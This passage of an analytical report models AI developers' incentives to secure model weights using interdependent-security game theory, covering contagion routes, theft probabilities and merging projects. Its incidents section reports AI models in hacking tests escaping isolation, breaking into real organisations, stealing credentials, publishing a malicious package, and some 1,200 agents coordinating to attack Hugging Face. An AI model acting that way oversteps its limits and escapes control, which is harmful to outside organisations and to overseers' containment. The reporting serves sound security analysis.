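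The network formula may understate the problem. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, an unprotected party is half as likely to suffer an incident that harms a given other party as one that harms itself. But if the developers' models are about equally good, nearly every theft that hurts its victim also erases much of the other developers' lead over the thief. Raising q to 0.2 lowers the limit for five developers from 131 to 82.

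How much this matters depends on how likely the other developers are to be robbed. Suppose there are five developers and each unprotected one has a 3% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one of a developer's four rivals loses a model is then about 11%, so the value of its own protection falls by 11%, which would rarely change its decision. If the chance for each rival is 30%, the value falls by 76%. A developer that believes its competitors can't keep out state-backed hackers might reasonably conclude that the capability will leak whatever it does. The reviews that called OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable could therefore weaken the case for security at a third company, even while embarrassing them into doing more.

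### When losses add up

The assumption so far has been that a second loss does no further harm. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) put this assumption in the title of another paper, *You Only Die Once*. It fits the case of a bomb on a plane, but a developer that has lost its lead through a rival's carelessness can still lose its own customers, reputation and unreleased work.

In the 2004 paper, Heal and Kunreuther add a parameter, here called a, that measures how far losses fail to add up. The cost limit becomes p(L − aX), which matches the original model when a is 1. If a is 0, a party loses the full amount again with each further loss, so X drops out and protection is worth pL whatever the others do. For the network of five parties with q = 0.1, the limit is 131 when a is 1, 166 when a is 0.5 and 200 when a is 0.

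AI developers probably fall between the extremes. A developer can hardly lose its lead over the same thief twice, but a second thief may do further damage. A company that worries mainly about its trade secrets has less reason to wait for its rivals to buy protection than one that worries mainly about a hostile state getting a similarly strong model from any developer.

### When protection also blocks contagion

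In Kunreuther and Heal's model, an airline can't check bags transferred from another airline, so its screening doesn't stop bombs in those bags. The Israeli airline El Al did check them. When protection also works against other people's failures, as a fully effective vaccine does, the incentive reverses. The more people get vaccinated, the less reason the next person has to do so, and free-riding returns.

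This can happen even when protection is far from complete. In *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, Chan and Ortiz let a party's protection block part of the harm from others. They find that the incentive reverses once the share still getting through falls below 1−p. With p = 0.2, protection only has to stop more than a fifth of that harm. Suppose it stops half. In the two-party example, protection is then worth 230 if the other party is unprotected and 200 if it is protected. At a cost of 215, each party would want to be protected only if the other wasn't, so one would end up paying for protection while the other free-rode.

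In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) finds that when infections can spread from user to user across a large network, the incentive to buy protection that stops infection completely falls as more users buy it. In an example with weaker protection, which reduces the chance of catching an infection from an infected contact from 50% to 10%, the incentive rises while few users are protected and falls once most of them are. The main difficulty could therefore be getting a small group to start buying protection.

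Kunreuther and Heal assume that a company's own protection does nothing against risks that reach it through other companies. For most computer security this looks too pessimistic, since a company that secures its network against direct attacks usually also makes it harder for an intruder to get in through a partner. The assumption is about right for leaked capability, because developer B's locks, guards and network limits can't stop a thief from running a model stolen from developer A. A developer may therefore have reason to free-ride on others' protection when the risk is an intrusion spreading between companies, but to wait for others to protect themselves first when the risk is losing its lead.

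### Imperfect and gradual protection

In the basic model, protection removes a party's own risk and the risk it passes to others, but RAND's experts could not agree on whether even much stronger measures would stop a top-priority state operation. Suppose protection only halves both p and q. In the network of five, a party would then pay up to 66 if the others were unprotected and 81 if they were protected, compared with 131 and 200 before. The others' protection therefore raises what the party would pay by only 15, down from 69. A developer would still have to allow for a theft from one of its rivals even if they had all done what they promised.

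Treating protection as all or nothing is another simplification. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan) cites an analysis in which allowing intermediate amounts changed the results only in a few cases of little practical importance. But allowing them can remove the coordination problem altogether. Suppose each of five developers can buy any number of units of effort at 20 each, and x units multiply its original p of 0.2 and q of 0.1 by e^(−x). A developer with no rivals would buy 2.30 units, and one whose four rivals bought none would still buy 1.88. The only equilibrium is for all five to buy 2.26, so they can't get stuck at zero, and contagion reduces their security very little.

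Being able to buy protection in small amounts also limits how much a developer will pay. Lelarge shows that, under fairly general conditions on how spending reduces risk, a party that cares only about expected costs never spends more than 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. If that expected loss is 200, it spends at most 74. If its only options were complete safety or no protection, it would pay up to 200 for complete safety.

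The risk of getting stuck is therefore greatest for large measures that are hard to adopt gradually. A developer can add security staff a few at a time, but moving model weights to an isolated network is closer to a yes-or-no decision and may slow research from the first day. A developer might reasonably make small improvements alone but refuse to take the large step until it saw its rivals do so.

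### Attackers who don't respond

Kunreuther and Heal's p and q stay the same however many parties protect themselves. This would suit accidents such as fires better than theft, yet Laszka and colleagues find that most models of interdependent security treat attackers as a fixed outside threat. In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) instead make the attacker a player who chooses whom to attack, so the probability of an attack is calculated within the model rather than estimated from rare events. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper also considers attackers who turn to whoever remains unprotected. If they do, a developer that holds out while its rivals improve faces a rising p, so the figures above all understate its reason to follow them.

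## Through what routes can a breach at one developer reach another?

In the interdependent-security model, q is the chance that one unprotected party's failure harms another. Among AI developers, the harm can be a shared consequence, as when a thief takes developer A's model and developer B loses its lead. It can also come through a shared route, in which an intruder gets into B through A or through something both use. B can often block a shared route, but it can't do anything about a shared consequence.

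Several incidents in 2026 show what can pass between developers through such routes. Nobody is known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights in any of them, although a theft by a capable state would probably stay hidden.

### Testing contractors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use Irregular, a security-testing company, to measure how well their AI models can hack. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. In the summer of 2026, all three developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into real organisations.

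Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and Claude took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after a similar coincidence of names. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure of an attack by its own model to 5 August and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta has not named the organisation that the model attacked.

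The companies describe Irregular's part somewhat differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment, and says Irregular told it about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Anthropic attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says either company could have caught it by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the logs in real time. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's.

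These accounts are reasonably consistent. Irregular ran a test environment that was open to the internet when it should have been closed. Anthropic and OpenAI ran models without their usual safeguards, with instructions saying there was no internet access, and relied on that being true.

The models harmed the outside organisations they attacked. Anthropic says the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems, so its weights were not within reach. Irregular's mistake affected each of the three developers separately, rather than one developer's failure causing another's. Anthropic would have been just as exposed if OpenAI's security had been perfect.

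A minor incident in a test at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to a breach spreading between developers. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token, a credential for a site where programmers store code, that another developer's AI agent had left in public view. The model used the token in its own attempt to get into the test's simulated network. The other developer was evidently Anthropic, which has said that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

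An intruder at a testing company could do more harm than Irregular's mistake did, because testers can use unreleased models with the safeguards turned down. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 took a similar route, through an outside vendor's environment.

Customers can also be tempted to free-ride on a supplier's security, leaving others to check it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so at least one of Irregular's test environments was open to the internet half a year before anyone noticed. If the problem was the same throughout, a proper check by any one customer could have protected all three. Each may have assumed that Irregular or another customer had already checked, although there is no direct evidence of this. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure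 on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests, so the repair also benefited every customer.

### Data contractors

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Programmers download it millions of times a day. The malicious code was available for only a few hours, but Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

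It is still unclear how much of that data belonged to the AI developers. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that it included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* says the hackers were allegedly asking $1 million for a copy, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the stolen files held even a few days of that work, a buyer could get it for far less than it cost to produce. Several developers would then lose an advantage through one theft at a company that none of them controlled.

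Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the hack might have exposed how developers build their products. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Mercor has since been looking for new customers in Asia, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A supplier that works for competitors may spread some know-how between them even without a breach.

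A data contractor does not need its customers' weights, and none of these reports suggests that Mercor held any. Whoever bought the data would still have to train a model, which takes a lot of computing power. The theft therefore revealed much less than a theft of weights would have, but it probably exposed more developers at once.

### Software packages

Developers build their products partly from free packages that thousands of other companies also use. In May 2026, self-spreading malware got into TanStack, a widely used set of these packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace those certificates. OpenAI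 found no evidence that anyone had reached its production systems or intellectual property.

The same malware infected the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) says the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's main infrastructure. But infected versions of Mistral's own packages, which customers use to connect to its models, were published as a result and stayed available for about three hours on each of two public registries. A break-in at one AI company can therefore lead others, possibly including competitors, to install infected software. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral reports getting the malware from the other.

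Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for sale at $25,000. The report is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with Mistral's account. Source code would help a thief run or imitate a model, but it is not the model itself.

A developer's own AI can also be the source of an infected package. In one of the Irregular tests, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and Anthropic says 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A rival AI developer that installed the package could have been breached in the same way.

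A developer can do a lot about this route on its own. OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that make a computer refuse very new package versions, since malicious ones are often discovered within hours. OpenAI says the settings would have stopped the infection, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

### Shared platforms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been coordinating on an improvised message board and that 684 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face said the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, as quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026).

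This was an externality, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents and a company outside the test suffered the break-in. To reach another frontier developer through Hugging Face, an intruder would have to tamper with files that the developer downloads, or steal credentials or private files that it keeps there. Neither Graber nor Mousicos reports that this happened. A developer that sells access to a closed model has little reason to store the weights on a sharing site, and the open-weight models there are already public.

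News of the break-in helped other developers. Anthropic began its own search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found its first three incidents by the next day. The organisations that Claude had attacked might otherwise have remained unaware, since the two that Anthropic initially reached had not detected anything.

### Cloud hosts and data centres

A model's weights have to be on the computers that run it, so cloud hosts and data centres are the suppliers through which an intruder could most directly steal them. Several developers may rent computers from the same host.

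The nearest documented case involved no frontier developer, but a smaller host, Fireworks AI, which helps companies run open models. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) says intruders used Fireworks AI's stolen internal credentials to get into Uber's account, which held drivers' personal details. At least 7,870 people in three US states were affected. The software company Notion said the breach also exposed some of its customers' data, including transcripts of AI chats. One set of stolen credentials apparently exposed data from two otherwise unconnected customers.

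If the same thing happened at a host that held weights for two frontier developers, both could lose their models in one operation. How likely this is depends on how well the host separates its customers and how many of its staff can reach their machines. The study of US datacentres that Perrigo reported on gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often a break-in at one customer would spread to another. A developer can encrypt its stored weights, but the chips need them decrypted to run the model, so the developer still depends on the host to some extent.

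### Staff who change employers

Engineers often move between AI companies and take what they know with them. Scale AI sued over an employee who left for Mercor, which also produces training data. According to The Verge Today, Scale alleges in the lawsuit that he had been in touch with several researchers at one of its customers and had tried to recruit Scale employees for Mercor. Both companies are suppliers, but people move between the developers in much the same way.

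An engineer who moves to another developer can remember a training method but not a file of weights. Such knowledge moves even when neither company has had a breach, so better security at the old employer would do little to stop it. But a spy who got through the vetting at one developer would look like a well-qualified applicant to the next. The Mercor theft may also have made it easier to find people who work on several developers' projects. Kannegieter says the stolen files allegedly included profiles of experts and videos of their interviews, which could help someone bribe or impersonate them.

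### How large the routes make q

In the earlier example of four rivals with a 3% chance of theft each, the shared consequence lowered the value of a developer's own protection by about 11%. Suppose instead that the only danger is an intruder moving from a rival's network to the developer's, and that this happens in one break-in in ten. Then q is 0.3%, and the four rivals lower the value of protection by only about 1.2%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess and may be too high, since the incidents of 2026 include just one small case of anything passing directly between two developers, the GitHub token.

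A supplier's failure has a different effect on incentives. Its probability doesn't depend on what rivals do, so the risk lowers the value of a developer's protection by the same proportion whether or not those rivals are protected. In the earlier network of five, a developer would pay up to 131 for protection if the others had none and up to 200 if they all had it. A 5% chance of supplier failure lowers these limits to about 125 and 190. Irregular's mistake and the TanStack malware therefore give a developer reason to check its suppliers, but little reason to wait for its rivals.

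The table gives a rough judgement of each route.

| Route | Risk that it adds | Can one developer close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing contractors | Small for weights, larger for misuse of unreleased models | Mostly, by isolating tests and monitoring them |
| Data contractors | Large for training data and plans, very small for weights | Partly, by sharing less or changing supplier |
| Software packages | Moderate, mainly through stolen credentials | Mostly, by delaying and checking new versions |
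| Sharing platforms | Small for closed models | Mostly, by keeping secrets off them and checking downloads |
| Cloud hosts and data centres | Unknown, but potentially the largest for weights | Partly, since the host controls the building and much of the hardware |
| Staff movement | Large for methods, small for weights | Partly, by limiting what each person can reach |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what closing a route can involve. Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models whose safeguards against hacking have been reduced to use a sealed environment, which by default connects only to the model, and to verify the seal before every test. It also asked them to keep the access keys outside that environment and to have a monitor that can stop a running test. Inside the company, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing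 access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

Much of the internal work began in April, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies. A developer can close most of these routes without its rivals' help once it has noticed them.

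## How much does one developer's security buy while the others stay exposed?

Even if a developer closes every route into its own systems, a thief can still steal a similar model from a rival. How much the developer's effort protects everyone else therefore depends on how well its rivals protect themselves.

### The chance of at least one theft

Let p_i be the chance that a thief steals developer i's model in a given year. For now, assume the thefts are independent, so that a theft at one developer makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that nobody loses a model is then the product of each developer's chance of staying safe, and the chance of at least one theft is

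1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the developers. With five equally capable developers at 20% each, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

If one of the five developers cuts its risk of theft from 20% to 1%, the chance of at least one theft across the group falls only from 67% to 59%. That developer has removed 95% of its own risk but only about 12% of the group's. If all five instead halve their risk to 10%, the group's risk falls to 41%.

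The figures in these examples are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If five developers each had a 20% chance of a theft per year, the chance of no thefts in three years would be only 3.5%. That would make 20% hard to believe if every theft came to light, but it is unlikely that every theft does. Using one figure for all developers is also a simplification, since some have publicly committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

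If developer i removes its risk completely, its term in the product rises from 1 − p_i to 1. The chance of at least one theft therefore falls by

p_i · Π(1 − p_j)

where the product now covers only the other developers. This is the chance that developer i would have been the only victim. In any year when a thief also succeeds elsewhere, the capability leaks whatever developer i does.

Removing one developer's 20% risk lowers the shared risk more when the others are safer. The reduction is 8.2 percentage points if the four rivals are each at 20%, 13.1 points if they are each at 10%, and the full 20 points if they are perfectly safe. The table shows what happens if the five developers cut their risk from 20% to 1% one after another.

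| Developers that have cut their risk to 1% | Chance of at least one theft | Fall due to the latest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | |
| 1 | 59.4% | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 49.8% | 9.6 points |
| 3 | 37.9% | 11.9 points |
| 4 | 23.2% | 14.7 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 18.3 points |

Each developer does the same thing, but the last one's cut lowers the shared risk more than twice as much as the first one's.

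Every developer's risk counts here, unlike in a strict weakest-link model, although the riskiest developer's counts most. If one developer has a 50% risk and four have 5%, the chance of at least one theft is 59%. Cutting the riskiest developer's risk to 5% would reduce this to 23%. Eliminating the risk at one of the other four would reduce it only to 57%.

### When break-ins are linked

Thefts at different developers are unlikely to be fully independent, because the developers share suppliers, have somewhat similar defences and face the same foreign intelligence agencies.

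Suppose each of the five developers still has a 20% annual risk of theft, but about half of it comes from a supplier they all use. Each year there is a 10% chance that the supplier fails and all five lose their models. If the supplier doesn't fail, each developer has an 11% chance of a separate theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 50%, compared with 67% if the risks were independent, because more of the thefts happen in the same years.

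Although the shared risk is now lower, a developer that removes only its own risk reduces the shared risk by 6.2 percentage points instead of 8.2, because a supplier failure still gives the thief access to the other four copies. In the extreme case, where either all five developers lose their models or none does, the shared risk is only 20%, but one developer's security does nothing to reduce it.

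Shared causes also limit what the developers can achieve together. If all five cut their separate risks to 1% each but leave the supplier risk unchanged, the chance of at least one theft is 14%. Without the supplier risk, it would be 5%.

Uncertainty about attackers has a similar effect even if the developers share no suppliers. If RAND's more pessimistic experts are right about state attackers, every developer's risk is higher. Suppose attackers are equally likely to be strong, which puts each developer's risk at 35%, or weak, which puts it at 5%. Each developer's average risk is still 20%, but the chance of at least one theft is 56%, and removing one developer's risk lowers that chance by only 5.2 percentage points.

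### What the developer itself gains

A developer deciding whether to buy protection will mostly count its own losses. Let ℓ be the private loss it suffers if a thief steals its own model, such as lost trade secrets and damage to its reputation. Let h be its share of the harm if a thief steals any developer's model, such as losing its lead. It suffers h only once, however many models the thief steals.

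Without protection, the developer expects to lose pℓ, plus h times the chance of at least one theft. Full protection removes pℓ and lowers the chance of at least one theft by p·Π(1 − p_j), so its gain is

p[ℓ + h·Π(1 − p_j)]

The part with h has the same form as the condition for computer networks in *You Only Die Once*, where Heal and Kunreuther give each party its own chance of infecting the rest. The only difference is that here every theft is certain to harm all the developers.

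The table below uses p = 0.2, ℓ = 10 and h = 40, with money in units of, say, $100 million. The last column gives the gain to society if the total shared harm is 1,000, of which the five developers together bear 200.

| Other developers fully protected | Gain to the developer | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.3 | 84 |
| 1 of 4 | 6.1 | 104 |
| 2 of 4 | 7.1 | 130 |
| 3 of 4 | 8.4 | 162 |
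| 4 of 4 | 10.0 | 202 |

The developer will not buy a measure that costs 8 if none of the others is protected, but it will if they all are. It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to be protected and also for everybody to be, as it was for the two airlines when screening cost 185. The same is true of an imperfect measure that only cuts the risk to 1%, because the gain is then 5.0 when the others are unprotected and 9.2 when they have all made the same cut.

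Whether a developer buys the measure depends heavily on how its losses split between private and shared. A developer with the same total stake of 50 would buy it whatever the others did if at least 33 of that stake were private.

To society, the measure is worth ten times its cost even if no other developer adopts it. The developer turns it down because it counts only 40 of the 1,000 in shared harm. It may be right that its security achieves little while the others stay exposed, but cutting the chance of a very large loss by 8 percentage points is still worth a lot. Even counting only the harm to the five developers, the measure would be worth 18.

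What could change the outcome depends on the cost:

- Below 5.3, each developer buys the measure whatever the others do.
- Between 5.3 and 10, each buys it if it is confident that the others will.
- Between 10 and 29, none buys it voluntarily, although all five would gain from a binding agreement to do so.
- Between 29 and 136, the five would lose money even by acting together, but society would gain.

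Over most of the range in which security is worth buying for society, reassurance among the developers is therefore not enough to get them to buy it. The range between 5.3 and 10 is also where a few early buyers might persuade the rest to follow.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

If each developer independently faces a 20% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 36% with two developers, 67% with five and 89% with ten. With the same ℓ and h, a developer's gain from protecting itself alone is 8.4 with one rival, 7.1 with two and 3.1 with nine. Two developers would therefore each buy the measure that costs 8 without waiting for the other, but three or more could get stuck with nobody protected.

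Varian, by contrast, finds that the number of parties makes no difference under weakest link when they are identical, so the three identical developers in the earlier example would still have a 90% chance of success if there were thirty of them.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how closely break-ins at different developers are linked. In Varian's model, the lowest effort sets a single chance of failure for the whole group, which would be right if an attacker who could beat one developer's defences could beat all others of the same quality. The any-theft formula assumes the thief has an independent chance at each developer. The real effect of the number of developers is probably somewhere between the two.

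The number of parties matters in Varian's model too when their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost, which then limits everyone's security. Suppose, for example, that every developer has a stake of 10 and a cost per unit of effort between 0 and 5, with all values equally likely.

| Number of developers | Average chance of failure, weakest link | Average chance of failure, total effort |
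|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 42% | 8% |
| 10 | 45% | 5% |

Under total effort, a larger group is safer because it probably includes a developer who can supply security at low cost. Under weakest link, the best security level for the group depends on the average cost, which doesn't tend to change as the group grows. The average chance of failure at the joint optimum therefore stays at 25%, and the gap between that and the chance of failure under the developers' actual choices grows with their number.

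A new developer can make things worse even if it is as careful as the average existing one. But these results don't show that closing any particular developer would help. For example, removing the developer with the lowest costs would leave Varian's weakest-link level unchanged.

### The debate on merging projects

One way to have fewer developers is to merge them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership mainly because market incentives, in their view, have pulled both companies away from the public interest, rather than because of theft. Other proposals give more weight to security.

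Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants countries and companies to pool their work in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he points out that the best security engineer currently helps only one project, which may not even be the one with the most capable model. He also thinks individual companies have too little bargaining power to get more secure chips from suppliers such as Nvidia. Under his plan, the partners would build secure chips and data centres before pooling their AI capabilities, because otherwise a thief would probably steal the combined result.

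In any case, companies may need government help to stop theft by determined states, according to a RAND finding that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking.) She takes no position on whether governments should centralize development, but warns that a poorly secured central project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

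The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each, and it could probably draw on the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so rival states might attack it harder and sooner, leaving less time to build defences.

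Merging the projects might not give attackers fewer ways in. In the comments on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader objected that a merged project with the same total resources should be easier to defend, since it would have, for example, one set of software libraries to check instead of three. The reply was that a government in a hurry might expand the project. Three companies with 100 employees each could become one project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy or a careless user. This seems a fair point about a crash programme, but the added risk would come from the expansion rather than from merging itself.

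In the same discussion, Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the trade-off with numbers he admitted were invented. In his example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide its effort, so Scher lowers the chance to 33% for each, but the chance of stealing at least one model rises to 70%.

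That conclusion assumes the break-ins are independent. If the three projects' defences either all hold or all fail, the thief's chance of success is 33%, and the single project is riskier. Even with independent break-ins, three projects would be safer if dividing the effort lowered the thief's chance against each to below about 21%.

The same test works for the five developers at 20%. If their risks are independent, merging them reduces the risk of a theft as long as the merged project's risk stays below 67%, so the merger would still help if attackers' chance of success tripled to 60%. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared supplier, the limit is 50%. If either all five would be breached or none would, the limit is 20%, and any extra danger from being a more valuable target means the merger raises the risk. The security case for merging is therefore strongest when the developers'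 weaknesses are unrelated.

Whether merging projects would improve security also depends on how secure separate companies could become. Another reader of the Forethought essay doubted that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, since the weakest would set the level. The reply was that each project only has to be secure enough, and that the US government could probably bring two to five of them to SL4 and perhaps SL5. If five developers each had an independent 1% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 4.9%, and a merged project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. But no developer is known to be near SL4 now.

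Forethought concludes that centralizing development in a single project would make model weights harder to steal but strengthen the motive to steal them, so the overall effect on theft is unclear. It thinks centralizing is more likely to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. Its best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. One opponent of centralizing later wrote in the comments that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The commenter was considering other risks besides theft, including companies racing each other.

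Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They list limited spread of AI capabilities as an advantage of a single US national project, and rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high for lightly regulated private companies. But they rate its risk of war as high, compared with medium for the private companies. They favour an international halt to frontier development over either approach.

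Developers might get some of the security benefits without a full merger. Brundage suggests that companies could share a site's physical security and power supply while keeping separate chips. A failure at the shared site could expose them all at once, but that risk could be worth accepting. If a shared site cut each of the five developers' separate risks of theft from 20% to 1%, and added a 5% chance of a failure that exposed them all, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 67% to 10%.

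Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting a model's weights and giving each founding country only a part, so a thief would have to steal from several countries rather than just one. If a thief needed all five parts and had an independent 20% chance of getting each, the chance of getting the whole model would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. This would protect stored copies but not a model in use.

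## Does the weakest-link picture hold when one developer is ahead?

The calculations so far have assumed that every developer's model is equally worth stealing, so a thief need only rob the least protected developer. But if that developer's model is behind the others, the thief gets a weaker model. The thief's gain depends on the best model it has stolen, so the strict weakest-link rule is accurate only if the models are nearly equal.

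### The best model stolen

Suppose developer A's model is 9 months ahead of the best open-weight model, which means that open-weight models will take 9 months to match it. Developer B's model is 6 months ahead and developer C's is 3 months ahead. A thief has an independent 20% chance of stealing each of them in a given year. Stealing B's model adds something only if the thief doesn't have A's, and stealing C's adds something only if the thief has neither A's nor B's. The expected lead lost is therefore

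0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 3.1 months

Making A completely secure cuts this loss by 47%, to 1.7 months. Securing B alone cuts it by 27%, and securing C alone cuts it by 12%. If the three models were equally good, securing any one of them would cut the loss by 26%.

The reason is easier to see if the lead is split into parts.

| Part of the lead | Who has it | Chance that it leaks | Expected loss |
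|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | A, B and C | 49% | 1.5 months |
| Next 3 months | A and B | 36% | 1.1 months |
| Last 3 months | A only | 20% | 0.6 months |

Each chance comes from the earlier formula for at least one theft, applied to the developers in that row. All three developers have to protect the first 3 months, but only A has to protect the last 3 months, because a failure at B or C can't leak them.

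A's security is therefore worth something even if its rivals have none. If thieves were certain to steal from both B and C, securing A would still save an expected 0.6 months. It would save nothing if the three models were equal. A also has less reason to wait for the others. If each developer's risk is 50%, exposed rivals lower the value of A's protection by 42%, compared with 75% when the models are equal.

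A trailing developer can still account for the most expected loss if its security is bad enough. Suppose C's risk of theft is 50% while A's and B's are 5%. Securing C cuts the expected loss by 65%, compared with 17% for securing A. But a theft from C alone never causes a loss of more than 3 months.

Counting in months also treats each month of lead as equally valuable, which may be wrong for a specific danger. If only A's model can break into power grids, a thief can't get that ability from B or C, and securing A removes the whole risk. Once all three models can do it, a thief can use any of them, and A's 6-month lead over C in general ability hardly matters for that danger.

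### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

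These scores convert very roughly into months. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, a lag of four to six months depending on the test used. Each point therefore corresponded to two or three weeks. At that rate, Google was about two months behind in October, and Fable 5.2 was about three months ahead of the previous best model when it came out.

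The lead doesn't stay with one company for long. A Google model released in early September had scored only 157. Soon after Fable 5.2 came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model at the top of the index. This fits Brundage's 2025 observation in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest.

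Different companies can also lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. A thief who mainly wanted a model for programming might have preferred Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

The public models therefore look much closer to equal than the example's 9, 6 and 3. Suppose two developers are 7 months ahead of open-weight models and a third is 5 months ahead, which is close to the October gaps. If each has a 20% risk of theft, securing either leader cuts the expected loss by 30%, and securing the third developer cuts it by 20%. The earlier any-theft calculation is a fair approximation for these models.

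### How far behind the open-weight models are

How much a thief can gain by stealing a frontier model depends on its lead over open-weight models, and estimates of that lead vary. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. That is longer than Epoch AI's average for roughly the same period.

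The estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by more than statistical error. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher gives six months. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to the public tests, which would make its own estimate too low.

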